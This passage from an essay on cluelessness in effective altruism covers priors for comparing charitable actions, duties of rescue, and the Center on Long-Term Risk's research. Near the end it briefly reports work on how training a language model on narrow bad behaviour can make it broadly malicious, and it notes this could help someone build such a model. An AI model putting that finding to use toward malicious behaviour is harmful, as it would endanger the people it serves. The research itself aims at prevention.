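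An entrant in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2026 competition defended a more careful version of ignoring the problem. The entrant imagines a gambler who has no memories and knows only that a box holds 100 balls, each red or blue. The gambler looks at 99 of them, finds that all are red, and must bet on the colour of the last one. If every arrangement of colours was equally likely at first, the last ball still has a 50 percent chance of being red. If simpler patterns were more likely, the chance is over 99 percent. The entrant sees no reason to think either starting assumption is more accurate, but argues that the gambler can sensibly act on the second because it makes the observations useful.

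The entrant proposes a similar assumption about actions. Before looking at any evidence, one assumes that the difference in value between two randomly chosen actions is usually no larger than the range of welfare a single individual might experience. A standard statistical formula shows what this does. If someone starts by expecting a difference of 0 with a standard deviation of τ, and an argument then suggests a difference of m with a standard error of σ, their new estimate (assuming bell-shaped distributions) is

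m × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

The figures below are illustrative.

| Effect of a gift | Suggested value (m) | Standard error (σ) | New estimate if τ = 10 | New estimate if τ = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a child from malaria | 10 | 2 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Changing the far future | 1 million | 10 million | 0.000001 | 500,000 |

Under the narrow assumption, the donor can ignore the far future and support the malaria charity. They can still take small chances of large effects seriously if the evidence is good, such as an estimate of the chance that one vote will decide an election. Under the wide assumption, speculation about the far future outweighs everything else. The entrant prefers the narrow assumption because it makes good decisions possible.

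The comparison with the gambler is weaker than it looks. If the gambler is wrong to favour simple patterns, red and blue are equally likely, so the gambler loses nothing by betting on red. A donor who is wrong to ignore the far future may lose or gain an enormous amount, and the same problem defeats the simpler wager. The narrow assumption is also hard to believe if it is about the actual differences between actions, which are probably huge because almost any action changes who is born later. The entrant could apply the assumption to expected differences instead, but would then be assuming that unforeseen effects nearly cancel out, which DiGiovanni disputes. Even if the defence succeeds, it supports malaria nets over speculative work on the far future, so many longtermists couldn't use it to justify their current priorities.

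### Honesty, compassion and saving two people

DiGiovanni thinks people who are clueless about the overall good still have reason to be honest, to care for those they love and to avoid cruelty. A promise to a friend is a reason to act even if nobody knows how keeping it will affect the year 3000. Vinding would add helping strangers to this list. If we come across someone in terrible pain, we should help them, even if we don't know whether doing so reduces suffering overall.

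In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni shares this intuition but isn't sure how far to trust it. If the reason to help is that suffering is terrible wherever it occurs, it seems arbitrary to help only people nearby. Love and friendship don't raise this problem, because the relationship is a reason to favour one person over another, but we have no such relationship with most strangers.

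The difficulty arises when numbers matter. Suppose Nora and Omar are drowning, and a passer-by can pull out both as easily as Nora alone. A duty to rescue people in danger is enough to explain why the passer-by should save both. Leaving Omar behind would fail him without helping Nora, so the explanation doesn't require adding up the benefits to each person.

Now suppose the passer-by can save either Nora and Omar or a third person, Priya, but is too far from Priya to save all three. The passer-by has the same duty to each of them. One could say that Priya's claim to help balances Nora's, so the passer-by should save Nora and Omar because Omar also has a claim. This gives the right answer without estimating the total consequences, but only if the passer-by counts just the people in the water. Each rescue would also help some future people and harm others, and if their claims counted too, the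 passer-by would be clueless again.

A defender can say that the duty to rescue applies only to people whose danger we can see and know how to relieve. That is a reasonable limit for a moral rule, but someone who adopts it is no longer trying to do the most good for everyone. DiGiovanni suggests that the intuition about saving two may instead come from giving some weight to bracketing. This would keep the intuition connected to consequences, but it would also keep bracketing's problems about how to group those consequences.

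*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* considers whether to give £1,000 to an anti-malaria charity. The cost to the donor is a modest reason against giving, and the good chance of protecting a child is a strong reason in favour. The paper proposes starting with such well-supported reasons and reaching an overall verdict only if they can be weighed against the rest. DiGiovanni's standard is what an idealised version of oneself would prefer. The paper objects that even someone who knew every fact about human happiness and insect experience might find no common scale for adding them up.

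One reader replied by grouping the effects differently. A child who survives will probably eat animals that suffer, which is also a well-supported effect. If one considers those animals separately and puts the child among the effects too uncertain to compare, the same method counts against the gift. The author admits that the donor may remain clueless about the overall answer. Another reader asked how the donor should then decide.

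DiGiovanni would trust the intuition about helping strangers only if the group one is trying to help is a natural one, not one invented to get the desired answer. One should also have good grounds to expect that the project helps that group overall and has no large effects of unknown direction on others whose welfare is about as easy to predict. To DiGiovanni, research on killing farmed invertebrates more humanely seems to meet these conditions. Persuading people to become vegan meets them less well, because of the wild animals that might live on the freed farmland. A commenter thought the effects on wild animals were much more speculative than the suffering on factory farms. DiGiovanni thinks current proposals for preventing digital suffering or human extinction fail the conditions.

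Rules against doing wrong are easier to defend. DiGiovanni thinks much less strict conditions are needed to show that people should refrain from something evil. A donor who wants to help strangers has to decide whose interests to count, but a fundraiser can be honest without counting anyone's.

### What people have done

The Center on Long-Term Risk has kept working to reduce s-risks since Clifton stepped down as its director over these doubts, and it now studies the doubts directly. Its *2025 Plans* introduced a research programme on "strategic readiness" to study when and how an intervention robustly reduces s-risks. Researchers would forecast near-term AI progress, work through scenarios and model the effects of possible interventions to identify the conditions under which to act. The center planned to devote most of its research effort to experiments with language models, partly to build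 expertise and working relationships with AI companies.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, those experiments came to focus on how models develop harmful personalities. Staff worked on the discovery that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it broadly malicious, and on a simple way to prevent this. Others at the center were drafting proposals for AI companies to use "safe Pareto improvements", ways of bargaining meant to leave every party at least as well off as it would have been otherwise. They also looked at when promoting these methods might undermine them.

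For 2026, the center planned to work out when it could safely put both lines of research into practice, how they might backfire, and which events would show that the time was right. It wanted to hire one researcher for this work and one to three for the experiments, and was trying to raise $400,000.

The center's work is an example of the research response. Its work on strategic readiness has remained largely private, so it has relatively few ways to affect outsiders. Its experiments have many more, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others have done follow-up work. A better understanding of how models become malicious should help companies prevent it, but could also help someone who wanted to build such a model. The center's plan to study backfire risks before acting is sensible, but its researchers can only clear an intervention if they can rule out every probability function on which it does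 harm.

Clifton instead moved part of his time to animal welfare grantmaking, where it is easier to see whom a project helps. That is one person's decision, and DiGiovanni's doubts about vegan advocacy show that changing causes doesn't guarantee an answer to cluelessness. Macroscopic Ventures supported work on the underlying philosophy by funding the prizes for the 2026 competition, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP*, its call for entries. Will Aldred, who designed the competition, reports that one hope was to find at least one new researcher worth funding for longer, and that the prize of up to $50,000 is still open.
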